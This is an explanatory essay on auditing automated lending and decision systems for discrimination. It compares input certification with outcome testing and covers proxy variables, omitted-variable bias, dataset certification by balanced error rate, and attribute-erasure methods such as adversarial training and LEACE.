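# Checking an AI system's inputs or testing its outcomes: two ways to verify how it behaves

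## What do input certification and outcome testing each check?

Input certification and outcome testing are two ways to verify that an automated system does not act on something it should ignore, usually a person's race or sex in a decision about a loan, a job or a home. Input certification means approving a system based on the features, redacted text or training data that go into it. Outcome testing means approving a system based on its decisions, prices, errors or behaviour, measured across groups or situations.

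A protected attribute is a trait that such a decision should not depend on. Which traits are protected depends on the law. For American lenders, the list comes mainly from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers race, religion, sex, national origin, age, marital status and income from public assistance, among other things.

Companies often defend their systems by pointing to the inputs. After a complaint that a man's Apple Card credit line was twenty times higher than his wife's, Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, said that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, a law review article on credit pricing, treats that answer as a typical mistake. Even if the input data did not include gender, men and women with the same finances could still have received different credit.

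### One loan application

For example, a 67-year-old woman applies for a mortgage. She has an age, a sex, a race, a state of health, financial habits and perhaps a plan to retire next spring. The lender records only some information about her application, including her income, debts, credit history, the size of the loan and, at some lenders, a log of her purchases. A careful lender deletes her age before passing the file on.

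The applicant's recorded features are the inputs, which Gillis writes as *x*. A model that the lender trained on past loans uses *x* to estimate how likely the applicant is to default. A pricing rule then turns the estimate into an outcome, *y*, which may be an interest rate, a fee or a refusal.

An inspector who certifies inputs reads the list of columns and perhaps the training data. The mildest version excludes the protected attribute. A stricter version also excludes proxies, which are permitted inputs that carry information about a protected attribute. The strictest allows only features from an approved list. Other versions are statistical, such as the Input Accountability Test that Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*.

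Input certification appeals to regulators because a company that keeps a record of its inputs can prove that a column, such as age, was absent. A human loan officer who has met an applicant knows roughly how old she is, and nobody can prove afterwards that her age played no part in the decision. The company can also provide this proof before it makes the first loan, and without collecting anyone's race. The rule is clear enough for an engineer to follow. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) calls this kind of fairness "extremely simple to guarantee", in the same passage that explains why it does not stop indirect bias.

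An outcome test checks a system's results and requires more information than input certification. The tester needs the results, each applicant's group, and a standard of comparison. A lender that never recorded race has to obtain or estimate it before anyone can compare prices by race, even though not recording it was supposed to be the safeguard.

An automated pricing rule exists before it is applied to any borrower, so a regulator can test its outcomes in advance, as Gillis and Spiess (2019) point out in *Big Data and Discrimination*. With human lenders, there was nothing to examine until real people had received prices. Gillis later set out a three-stage procedure for the test. First, the lender chooses its inputs and algorithm. The regulator then applies the resulting rule to a set of hypothetical borrowers, which it can keep secret so that the lender can't tune the model to the test.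 Finally, the regulator examines the spread of prices and judges whether the differences between groups amount to discrimination.

Judging the outcomes is difficult. Gillis suggests asking whether the rule gives the same price to borrowers who are "similarly situated", that is, alike in every respect that may legitimately affect the price. Somebody has to decide which respects those are. If the tester compares only people with equal incomes, the comparison hides part of a racial gap in prices, and also matching them on wealth and credit score hides more of it. Gillis acknowledges that this is a normative choice, which the regulator cannot settle with data. As an alternative, Gillis proposes comparing the new rule with a baseline, such as the lender's old way of pricing, to see whether the gaps grew or shrank.

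### Treatment, impact and how to measure them

American law has two main concepts of discrimination, which call for different evidence. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, including by using a proxy chosen for that purpose. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification.

The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes how disparate treatment and disparate impact claims work in employment cases. A worker alleging disparate treatment typically shows that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified, and lost a job that stayed open or went to someone outside the group. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason, and the worker must prove that the reason is a pretext. In a disparate impact case, the worker starts by showing a difference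 in selection rates. The employer may answer with a business justification, but the worker can still win by pointing to another practice that would have met the employer's needs with less harm. Disparate impact doctrine grew out of a dispute with an employer that introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day the Civil Rights Act's ban on job discrimination took effect.

Gillis argues that in practice even disparate impact cases, like disparate treatment cases, have mostly been about inputs rather than outcomes. Once the plaintiff shows a gap in outcomes, the parties argue about which policy caused it and whether the lender had a good reason for that policy.

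The simplest measure of a gap is the selection-rate ratio, the share of one group selected divided by the share of the comparison group. Suppose a lender approves 30 of 100 older applicants and 50 of 100 younger ones:

$$\frac{30/100}{50/100} = 0.6$$

A ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign, based on federal hiring guidelines from 1978, but it is not proof of discrimination. The older applicants may have had lower incomes, which would produce a ratio of 0.6 even if the lender's model carried no trace of age.

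A paired test reveals more about the reason for a decision. The tester submits two cases that differ only in a signal of the protected attribute and compares the results. *Fairness Invariants* (2026), a paper on finding unfair behaviour in decision-making software, changes the protected attribute and holds the rest of the record fixed, except where the change forces another one. For example, a record that switches from male to female must also switch from "husband" to "wife". According to the textbook chapter, tests that flip a single attribute are brittle because it is hard to decide what else should change along with sex or race.

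A paired test can be uninformative if the system has already passed an input check. If the model never receives the applicant's age, changing the age in the file and resubmitting it must produce the same price, so the test adds no new information. To be informative, the pair has to differ in something the model does receive that might reveal age, such as the pattern of purchases.

### Why blindness is not enough

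Information about an attribute can remain in a system's inputs after the attribute itself is deleted. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known early statement of this point. Its motivating example was an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups by browsing, location and shopping, so that a credit card company could choose which card to show each visitor.

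"Catalog of Evils", an appendix to the paper by Dwork and colleagues, lists ways a system might discriminate. The first is blatant discrimination, in which the system checks whether someone belongs to a group and treats members worse. The second is discrimination by redundant encoding, in which the system checks something else that is in practice equivalent to membership. More generally, redundant encoding means that several inputs contain the same information, so removing one does not remove the information. Dwork and colleagues call this a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", the policy of ignoring attributes such as race and sex. They cite an informal study of Facebook users that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends, so deleting his own answer would not have hidden his interest.

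Redlining is a familiar example. For decades, American banks limited mortgages in particular neighbourhoods, and federal regulators contributed to the practice. The banks cited risk, and the burden fell on Black communities. Lenders didn't need to ask for an applicant's race, because the address served as a proxy for it.

Dwork and colleagues extend the redlining example by noting that such encodings "need not be explicitly known or recognized as such" to have a discriminatory effect. A banker with a redlining map understood what it was for, but a model trained on months of online activity can arrive at an equivalent of the map without anyone having drawn it. Someone certifying a list of inputs can remove the proxies people have noticed but has no obvious way to remove the others. These may not be single columns. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a name on a résumé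 as an example of a proxy that stands alone, and a person's browsing history as one that works only in combination. The same paper traces the objection further back, to work on data mining by Dino Pedreschi and colleagues in 2008.

The policy of blindness later became known as "fairness through unawareness". *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) gives the standard definition, which counts an algorithm as fair if its decision process makes no explicit use of a protected attribute. According to that paper, the idea began as a baseline for other methods to beat and later gained some support in its own right. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) connects it with race-blind policies in education, housing, credit and criminal justice. Researchers have documented discriminatory practices under formally blind rules in all four areas.

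Purdy and Glass (2020) built a tool for Oregon's child welfare agency that estimates whether a child returned to their family will be able to stay there. Their paper, *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness*, has an appendix on misconceptions they often encountered. One was that deleting race from the training features makes a model fair. Another was that a model is fair if race, once included, is not statistically significant. But significance in such a model measures only what race adds after the other variables are accounted for. If those variables already carry the same information, race adds little, and the model passes the check because race is redundantly encoded. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) was still explaining that leaving gender or ethnicity off a résumé is generally insufficient to ensure fairness.

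### Recoverable and used

Gillis used mortgage applications from the Boston area to test how well age and marital status could be predicted from the remaining columns when each was removed. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.84 for age (above or below the local median) and 0.9 for marital status. The data contained mostly traditional credit variables, so Gillis regards these figures as a lower bound on what a lender with richer data could recover.

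An attribute is recoverable if some predictor can infer it from the remaining inputs, and it is used if its inferred value changes the system's decision. The experiment shows that an applicant's age is recoverable from the file, but not that a lender's model uses it. People often conflate the two, which causes a good deal of confusion about both kinds of check.

Suppose two lenders collect the same types of data, and only the purchase log reveals age. One lender's trained model gives the log no weight. The other's raises the price when the purchases look like a retired person's. Age can be inferred from the data at both lenders, but only the second model uses it. An inspector comparing only the lists of inputs would have to pass both lenders or fail both, because the lists are identical.

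Real models are seldom so clear-cut. The log may show unpaid bills as well as age, and unpaid bills are a legitimate reason to charge more. Gillis doubts that anyone can usually separate a variable's role as a proxy for a protected attribute from the other information it carries. The risk that a model will reconstruct a protected attribute also depends on why that attribute predicts the outcome. If race predicts default only because it tracks wealth, reconstructing race adds less to the accuracy of a model that has good data on wealth. But if the attribute affects the outcome directly, as age may affect repayment of a long loan, better data just makes the hidden attribute easier to learn.

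Recent work on medical imaging argues against judging a model unfair just because a patient's group can be recovered from it. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may encode only features relevant to the disease and still reveal a patient's group, because the disease is more common in that group. Removing the group information can also widen the gap in error rates between groups. On one Dutch benchmark, the gap was 0.05 under ordinary training and 0.31 after they made the model's internal representation nearly uninformative about group membership.

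Recoverable information can still be harmful. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased most of the easily readable traces of sex, race and age from the image data behind a set of chest X-ray classifiers. The classifiers' age-related gaps in missed disease shrank, which suggests that they had relied on something associated with age. Finding this out required both changing the data and measuring the results.

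An input certificate describes the model's inputs, *x*, but the applicant cares about the outcome, *y*. If the permitted inputs, in any combination, carried no information about her age, no model could act on it and the certificate would be enough. Mortgage files clearly do carry such information, so under what conditions does certifying the inputs ensure that the model does not act on age?

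## How can a model act on an attribute it was never given?

A lender trains a default model on past loans. The training procedure compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did and adjusts the weight on each input to reduce the errors. Suppose older borrowers defaulted more often on long mortgages, for reasons the other inputs don't capture. If the data includes age, the procedure gives age a weight. If the lender deletes age, the model underestimates default risk for older borrowers and overestimates it for younger ones. Training can correct part of that error by giving more weight to inputs that are more common among older borrowers, which might include regular pharmacy purchases or the absence of childcare payments.

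A model can use a stand-in for age without anyone intending it to. An engineer looking through the finished model may find nothing that resembles an age variable, because the stand-in may be a sum spread over fifty small weights. To allow for this, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, look for proxies in a model's "constituent behavior", the parts of its calculation, as well as in its list of inputs.

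### Many weak traits

In a simple example, a purchase log records *k* yes/no traits for equal numbers of older and younger applicants. 60% of the older group and 40% of the younger group have each trait, and the traits are independent within each group. One trait is a poor guide to age. Guessing "older" whenever it is present is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Its correlation with age group is only 0.2, so an inspector would probably leave it in the file.

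A model can count the traits and guess "older" when an applicant has more than half of them. Older applicants have 0.6*k* traits on average and younger ones 0.4*k*, so the distance between the averages grows in proportion to *k*, while the random scatter around each average grows only with the square root of *k*. With 101 traits, the two groups barely overlap and the majority rule is right 98% of the time, though no single trait is any more predictive than before. Dwork and colleagues described group membership as "embedded holographically" in months or years of online activity. Each piece of that activity carries a little information about the person's group. Free text can hold far more such clues than a purchase log, which matters when language models read redacted documents.

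So far this shows only that age is recoverable. To see whether a model uses it, suppose that default depends on age group with weight *c* and that the traits have no effect of their own. If *c* is 10 percentage points, the older group's default rate is 10 points higher. A linear model that never receives age, trained on plenty of loans, still predicts part of that gap:

| Number of traits | Majority rule identifies the group | Share of the original gap restored |
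|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 4% |
| 11 | 75% | 31% |
| 25 | 85% | 51% |
| 101 | 98% | 81% |

The model predicts a default rate about 5 points higher for the older group when it has 25 traits, and about 8 points higher when it has 101. The original difference was 10 points.

### Omitted-variable bias

The last column follows from a standard result in statistics called omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a variable that helps predict the outcome, the variables correlated with it absorb part of its weight. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, use this result to analyse risk scores in American criminal courts. If an input would have weight β with the attribute in the model, its weight γ after the attribute is gone becomes

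$$\gamma = \beta + c\,\alpha$$

where α is the input's weight in a separate regression that predicts the attribute from the remaining inputs. The term *c*α is the proxy effect. It is a mechanical fact about regressions, as Yang and Dobbie stress, and holds whether or not any of the inputs causes the outcome.

In the example β is zero, so each trait's weight is purely a proxy effect. All the traits are alike, so they share one α, which is the covariance between age group and the trait count divided by the variance of the count. The covariance is 0.05*k*. The variance has two parts: 0.24*k* from scatter within the groups (0.6 × 0.4 for each trait) and 0.01*k*² from the difference between the group averages. Therefore

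$$\alpha = \frac{0.05k}{0.24k + 0.01k^2} = \frac{5}{k+24}$$

Older applicants have 0.2*k* more traits on average, so the gap in predictions is

$$c \times \frac{5}{k+24} \times 0.2k = c \times \frac{k}{k+24}$$

The fraction *k*/(*k*+24) is also the share of the variation in age group that a linear regression on the traits explains. This holds for any linear model and any attribute with two values. The better the remaining inputs predict the attribute, the more of its effect they restore.

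These numbers assume that the traits are independent within each age group, that the model is linear, and that there are enough past loans to estimate all the weights accurately. Independence matters most, and real habits overlap. For example, people who buy reading glasses also tend to visit pharmacies. If every pair of traits had a correlation of just 0.1 within each age group, 101 traits would restore 28% of the gap instead of 81%, and no number of further traits would take the share above 30%. A more flexible model could raise the share, because with enough data it explains at least as much of the variation in age as a linear one.

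Yang and Dobbie work through a smaller, invented case with one input, criminal record. A model predicts which of 100 defendants, half Black and half white, will fail to appear in court. 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a record. When the regression includes race, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk and being Black adds 33.0. When the regression leaves race out, the weight on a record rises to 70.7 points, and the extra 16.6 points are the proxy effect. Average predicted risk is 0.32 for white defendants and 0.67 for Black defendants with the proxy effect, and 0.37 and 0.64 without it.

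The inflated weight applies to everyone with a record. The model that excludes race gives a white defendant with a record a predicted risk of about 0.82, which would be about 0.74 without the proxy effect. Reconstruction works on averages, so it also penalises people outside the group who resemble it on paper.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* describes an experiment on real data. The researchers relabelled successful members of a disadvantaged group as unsuccessful in the training data, then trained classifiers without the protected attribute. Because the relabelling depended on group membership, a classifier could reproduce it selectively only through proxies. The researchers tested the classifiers on unaltered records and measured the gap between groups in the share of truly successful people each classifier identified.

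The results depended heavily on how well the other inputs predicted the protected attribute. In a benchmark about high incomes, they predicted sex with an area under the curve of 0.93, and relabelling every successful woman widened the gap from 0.08 to 0.55. In a dataset on reoffending, they predicted race with a score of only 0.69, and the same relabelling left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.17 before and 0.15 after. The bias remained, but the classifier identified fewer successful people in both groups because it could not tell the groups apart well enough to confine the error to one.

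### Removing the strongest proxies

Deleting proxies one at a time, strongest first, and checking again after each deletion works slowly when there are many weak ones. Deleting 50 of the 101 traits lowers the restored share from 81% to 68%, and bringing it below 10% requires deleting 99.

The procedure looks more effective than it is when there is a strong proxy among weak ones. Suppose the file contains 100 of the weak traits and one strong trait, which 90% of older applicants and 10% of younger applicants have. The strong trait alone would restore 64% of the gap, so an inspector would certainly delete it. But all 101 traits together restore 86% of the gap, and the 100 weak traits still restore 81% after the deletion.

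Checking one column at a time can also miss columns that reveal an attribute only in combination. For example, half the applicants in each age group might shop online and half might pay by cheque, with older applicants doing both or neither and younger applicants doing exactly one. Neither habit alone is correlated with age, but together they identify every applicant's age group. A decision tree can use this pattern, but a linear model cannot.

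Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, designed a test for such non-linear proxies. They start with a rejected applicant, say a woman, and alter her income, contract length and spending until the lender's model approves her. They then run the altered profile through a second classifier, trained to predict sex from the same inputs, and count it as a warning sign if she is now classified as a man. They found that models trained without sensitive attributes often remained biased by this measure. The warning is not conclusive, because higher income may make the second classifier more likely to predict that an applicant is a man, and a lender has a legitimate reason to consider income.

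Deleting inputs does work if the inspector removes enough of them. In the relabelling experiment, the researchers removed the input most correlated with the protected attribute, retrained the model, and repeated this until a classifier could predict the attribute no better than chance. The false labels did less harm as the proxies weakened.

Deleting an input removes its proxy effect *c*α from the formula, but it also removes β, the information the input carries about the outcome among people of the same group. Yang and Dobbie quote an official at Philadelphia's probation department on this problem: "If you wanted to remove everything correlated with race, you couldn't use anything."

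In practice, designers delete some proxies and keep others. Yang and Dobbie reviewed eight widely used criminal justice tools, all of which left out race but used criminal history or records of past crime. The US Parole Commission dropped employment and education from its risk score because they were "heavily correlated with race", but it kept prior convictions. PredPol, a tool that forecasts where crimes will occur, used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Its documentation said that leaving out demographic information "eliminates the possibility" of civil rights violations, even though redlining worked by using place as a proxy for race. Yang and Dobbie conclude that this approach throws away legitimate information and still leaves proxy effects behind.

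### Training with the attribute, then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to keep the inputs and remove only their proxy effects. The analyst first fits the regression with the protected attribute included, so that the weights on the other inputs don't also reflect the attribute's effect. To make predictions, the analyst then gives every person the same value for the attribute, the population average. The attribute therefore cannot raise or lower one person's prediction relative to another's, and using the average keeps the overall level of the predictions right.

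The method attributes the whole effect in the purchase log to age rather than the traits, so every applicant gets the same prediction and the gap disappears. In Yang and Dobbie's court example, a record adds the same 54.1 points for any defendant who has one, but a gap of 0.27 remains between the average Black and white defendants because a larger share of Black defendants have records.

Whether that remaining gap is fair depends on the records. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a criminal record overstates their risk, and averaging out race does not correct this. An outcome such as rearrest would also be distorted. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge both problems. Their alternative is to fit the model only to white defendants and apply the resulting weights to everyone, since they reason that records and arrests may be more accurate for white defendants.

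The method also becomes harder to apply as redundant encoding gets stronger. If the other inputs almost determine the attribute, the regression has few cases that help separate the attribute's effect from theirs. With 101 traits, the lender needs about five times as many past loans to estimate the effect of age as precisely as it could if the traits revealed nothing about age.

Pope and Sydnor tested their approach on data from a US programme that directs unemployed workers to reemployment services. They argue that the approach preserves accuracy better than banning contentious variables. Yang and Dobbie used records from New York City's pretrial system and found substantial proxy effects in nearly all commonly used algorithms. Either of their corrected models would have substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained.

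The legal objection is that the analyst trains the model on the attribute the system is supposed to ignore. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, include such models among possible remedies, but Yang and Dobbie quote them as conceding that the process itself "explicitly discriminates". Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that courts will probably treat fairness methods that take race into account as "algorithmic affirmative action". They read the university admissions cases as barring numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose.

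Yang and Dobbie reply that nobody's own race enters their prediction, and that courts already tolerate some official uses of race, including census questions and descriptions of suspects. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, challenges the premise of the dispute, arguing that scholars who defend these methods as affirmative action have already assumed that preventing bias against Black people discriminates against white people. Ho and Xiang's warning seems to apply less to Pope and Sydnor's method than to most, because although the method estimates a weight for race, it multiplies that weight by the same number for everyone.

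An inspector who certifies models by their inputs will find race only in the corrected model's training data, and so will reject the model without proxy effects and approve the blind one, which has them. As of 2020, Yang and Dobbie knew of nobody using either of their corrected models, probably for that reason. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission came close when it controlled for race and county while estimating a proposed risk scale, then left both out of the scale.

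### When reconstruction does not occur

The proxy effect is a product, *c*α, so it disappears if either factor is zero. The factor α is near zero when the remaining inputs are poor predictors of the attribute. This may be true of a short application form with a few weakly related questions, but probably not of a year of card transactions. An inspector can measure how well the inputs predict the attribute before anyone trains a model, and one kind of statistical certificate relies on that measurement.

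In the second case, *c* is zero because the attribute adds nothing to the prediction once the model has the other inputs. If older borrowers default more often only because their incomes are lower, an age proxy can't improve the predictions of a model that has accurate incomes, even if the purchase log reveals everyone's age. The predictions will still differ between age groups because their incomes differ.

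Designers often claim to be in this second case on weak evidence. The developers of a tool that predicts violence by people with mental disorders removed race and reported that accuracy changed "only trivially". Accuracy would hardly change whether race added nothing or proxies had replaced it almost completely. A better check is to compare the blind model's predictions with those from Pope and Sydnor's method. In a linear model, any difference between the two in the size of the gap between groups is the proxy effect, but a lender can calculate this only if it has recorded the attribute.

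## Can a dataset be certified so that no model trained on it discriminates?

A model cannot act on an applicant's age if its inputs carry no information about age. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) turns this fact into a test that an inspector can run before anyone builds a model. The inspector removes the protected attribute and tries to predict it from the remaining columns. If even the best predictor does badly enough, no model that uses only those columns can have a selection-rate ratio of 0.8 or lower. This guarantee holds even if a lender designs the model to exclude older people.

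In the paper's version of the problem, Alice runs a hiring algorithm and Bob has to verify it. Bob sees Alice's data but not her algorithm, so she can keep the algorithm secret.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of how well Bob can predict the attribute. If 90% of applicants are younger, a predictor that labels everyone "younger" is right 90% of the time and has learned nothing. Feldman and colleagues use the balanced error rate (BER) instead, which is the average of a predictor's error rates on the two groups:

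$$\text{BER} = \frac{P(\text{labelled younger} \mid \text{older}) + P(\text{labelled older} \mid \text{younger})}{2}$$

A predictor that labels everyone "younger" is wrong about all of the older group and none of the younger group. Its balanced error rate is 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Balanced accuracy is one minus this rate.

### From a biased decision to a prediction of age

The proof treats each lending decision as a guess about the applicant's age. Suppose a model approves a share *b* of older applicants and a share *s* of younger ones, and the ratio *b*/*s* is 0.8 or lower. Then *s* is at least 1.25*b*. An observer who sees only the decisions guesses that everyone with a loan is younger and everyone without one is older. This is wrong for the older applicants who got loans, a share *b* of their group, and for the younger applicants who did not, a share 1 − *s* of theirs. So

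$$\text{BER} = \frac{b + 1 - s}{2} \le \frac{b + 1 - 1.25b}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{b}{8}$$

Any model with a ratio of 0.8 or lower can therefore be used to predict age from the permitted columns alone, with a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − *b*/8. If no predictor using those columns can achieve an error rate that low, then no model using them can have a ratio of 0.8 or lower.

The proof also works in reverse. Suppose someone finds a predictor of age with a balanced error rate of 1/2 − *b*/8 or lower. A hostile lender could approve everyone the predictor labels younger. If this rule approves a share *b* of the older group, then by the same algebra it approves at least 1.25*b* of the younger group, which gives a ratio of 0.8 or lower.

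When *b* is 0.3, the threshold is 0.4625. A lender that approves 30% of older applicants and 37.5% of younger ones is exactly at that threshold. The dataset can't be certified if any predictor of age group has a balanced accuracy above 53.75%. A single weak trait from the purchase log would be enough, since it identified the age group 60% of the time.

Feldman and colleagues tried the test on 118 firefighters' promotion exams from a Supreme Court case, 1,000 German loan records and 48,842 American income records. They also made altered versions of each dataset that revealed less about the protected attribute. They trained three kinds of classifier and compared the ratios with what the certificate allowed. All three original datasets produced ratios below 0.8. Among the certified datasets, only a few very close to the threshold did, which the researchers attributed to error in estimating *b*.

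### The auditor's predictor

The theorem concerns the best possible predictor, but an auditor can only try particular ones. Feldman and colleagues used a support vector machine, a standard classifier, and adjusted it to minimise balanced error approximately, because minimising it exactly is computationally intractable. They call Alice's algorithm "fair with respect to Bob", which is an important qualification. Age is certainly recoverable if Bob predicts it successfully, but he may fail just because his predictor is weak.

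For example, the columns for online shopping and cheques reveal age only in combination. A linear predictor of age would have a balanced error rate of 0.5 on them, so Bob would certify them, even though a decision tree would make no errors.

A certificate therefore depends on the strongest predictor the auditor tried. Feldman and colleagues see an advantage in this, since "a better classifier provides a more sensitive detector" of bias. As lenders' models get better at finding subtle patterns, so do auditors' predictors. But this only helps if auditors repeat the test, because a lender may train its model years after the audit, using methods the auditor didn't have.

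### Lenders that approve few people

The threshold also depends on *b*, which the auditor can't know for a model that doesn't exist yet, so Feldman and colleagues estimate it from past decisions in the data. As *b* approaches zero, the threshold approaches 0.5. The best predictor for any dataset does at least as well as a coin toss, so the certificate becomes meaningless. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many people from a protected group and hiring very few of them.

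Suppose 2% of younger applicants and no older ones attended a summer programme, and nothing else in the data helps predict age. The best predictor labels those who attended as younger and everyone else as older. Its balanced error rate is 0.49, well above the 0.4625 needed to pass. But a very selective lender could approve only people who attended the programme, which would mean 2% of younger applicants and no older ones. The ratio of the older group's approval rate to the younger group's would then be zero.

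Menon and Williamson (2017) showed in *The cost of fairness in classification* that if a model's decisions, read as guesses about age, have a balanced error rate of 0.4 or lower, the selection-rate ratio must be 0.8 or lower. A balanced error rate above 0.4 does not guarantee a ratio above 0.8, because the error rate can be arbitrarily close to 0.5 while the ratio is very low. Their example is a model that selects nobody, for which the ratio is strictly 0/0, but the summer programme shows the same thing with a defined ratio.

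Their replacement test gives the two kinds of error different weights. For a ratio of 0.8, mistakes about older applicants count for 5/9 and mistakes about younger applicants for 4/9. Then

$$\frac{5}{9}\,b + \frac{4}{9}\,(1 - s) \ge \frac{4}{9} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \frac{b}{s} \ge 0.8$$

The threshold is now 4/9 regardless of how many people a lender approves. A predictor that labels everyone older scores 4/9, so a dataset passes only if no predictor scores lower. The summer programme data fail because the best predictor scores about 0.436. In effect, a dataset passes only if no pattern of inputs is more than 1.25 times as common among younger applicants as among older ones. Few real loan files are likely to meet that standard, and the auditor still has to find the best predictor.

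Both tests assess what a model could do with the data, not what a particular lender's model does. The two lenders with identical purchase logs would both fail because the logs reveal age, although only one lender's model used that information. Failing is a reason to examine a lender's decisions, but it isn't evidence that the lender discriminated.

### Repairing the data

If a dataset fails, Alice can ask for a repaired version. Feldman and colleagues repair a numerical column by ranking people within their own group. Everyone at the same rank then gets the same new value, which is the median of the groups' values at that rank. In their invented example, women average 550 on a test and men average 400. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 hold the same rank in their groups, so both receive 625. After the repair, the two groups have identical distributions of scores, and the order within each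 group is unchanged. The researchers compare this to the Texas law that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the state university. That law ranks students within schools instead of within races.

The proof that a repaired column reveals nothing applies only to single columns. The method repairs each column separately, so combinations of columns can still reveal the attribute. For example, it would not change the columns for online shopping and cheques, because each habit is equally common in both age groups, even though the two columns together could still reveal a person's age group.

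Repair also requires the lender to know each person's group, which blindness was supposed to keep out. The lender needs it to find the person's rank within the group, including for new applicants. Ho and Xiang's warning about race-conscious methods seems to apply more directly to repair than to Pope and Sydnor's averaging method, because repair would change a person's inputs based on their own race.

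### Removing an attribute from a learned representation

Column-by-column repair does not suit text or images, where the useful information is spread across thousands of words or pixels. A neural network called an encoder can turn each document or image into a list of numbers, known as a representation. Fair representation learning trains the encoder to keep what is useful for prediction and discard the protected attribute. The organisation that holds the data can then give the representations to others to train their own models on.

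The appeal of this approach comes from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If *A* is the attribute, *R* the representation and *g*(*R*) the output of any model that receives only *R*, then

$$I(g(R); A) \le I(R; A)$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing the representation cannot add information about age. If *R* contains none, every later model will approve older and younger applicants at the same rate, however powerful the model and whatever its designer intends. The guarantee lapses if a buyer adds new inputs, such as postcodes, or uses the model on a different population.

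Showing that the representation retains no information about the attribute is the hard part. The usual method trains the encoder against an adversary, a second network trained to predict the attribute from the representation. The encoder learns to make the adversary fail, and training stops when the adversary does no better than chance.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an adversary's failure to predict a demographic attribute reliably shows that the attribute has been removed. They trained an encoder on about 166,000 tweets to predict whether each was positive or negative, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race. After 50 rounds of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time on a sample with equal numbers from each group. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with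 the same architecture on the same data. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

An auditor using Feldman and colleagues' test with *b* at 0.3 would have certified these representations after relying on the original adversary, but rejected them after training a new attacker. On another task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, the new attacker identified race 63.1% of the time.

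Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries reduced the leak in some cases, but none removed it completely. Using five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% on the first task, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the task. These tweets were an extreme case, because the race labels came from an earlier model that relied partly on the users' choice of words. However, newly trained attackers also recovered gender and age from a different, existing set of tweets, whose compilers had labelled the users by hand. Elazar and Goldberg advise against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive features from text.

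### Guarantees against limited kinds of predictor

Another approach is to prove that a certain class of predictors must fail. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) does this for linear predictors. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions, removes the directions correlated with the attribute, and then reverses the rescaling. This gives both groups the same average on every number in the representation while changing the data as little as possible.

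Under the usual measures of error, a linear predictor can do no better with individual records than it could if each record were replaced by its group's average. If the groups' averages are identical, it therefore can do no better than giving everyone the same answer.

Nonlinear predictors can still infer a protected attribute after linear erasure. Suppose every older applicant has the value 0 on some feature, while half of younger applicants have −1 and half have 1. Both groups average 0, so LEACE doesn't change the feature, but squaring it gives 0 for every older applicant and 1 for every younger one. Even a linear score can discriminate once a lender adds a cut-off. Approving everyone with a value above 0.5 would approve half of the younger applicants and none of the older ones. So a certificate of linear erasure doesn't ensure equal approval rates, even for simple models.

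He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, identified a further problem when the attribute is associated with the outcome. Suppose 30% of older borrowers and 20% of younger ones default. Let *m*<sub>D</sub> be the average representation of those who default and *m*<sub>R</sub> the average for those who repay. If older and younger borrowers have the same average within each of these classes, the overall difference between the age groups is

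$$(0.3 - 0.2)\,(m_D - m_R)$$

This is zero only if *m*<sub>D</sub> and *m*<sub>R</sub> are equal, and then a linear model can no longer predict default. Erasing age from the whole population therefore either removes the linear signal about default or leaves age linearly predictable among people with the same repayment outcome.

He and colleagues found such leaks when they applied LEACE to four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. They note that LEACE's guarantee holds only for the data used to fit it, so it may not hold for new people. Their alternative removes the attribute separately within each outcome class. For a lender, this would hide age among borrowers with the same repayment record but keep differences between age groups that follow from their default rates. Whether those differences are acceptable is the normative question Gillis raised about "similarly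 situated" borrowers.

*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) extends such guarantees beyond linear predictors, giving a bound for any later predictor from a chosen family of smooth functions. But the permitted gap grows with the size of the functions allowed, and a buyer might use a model from outside the family.

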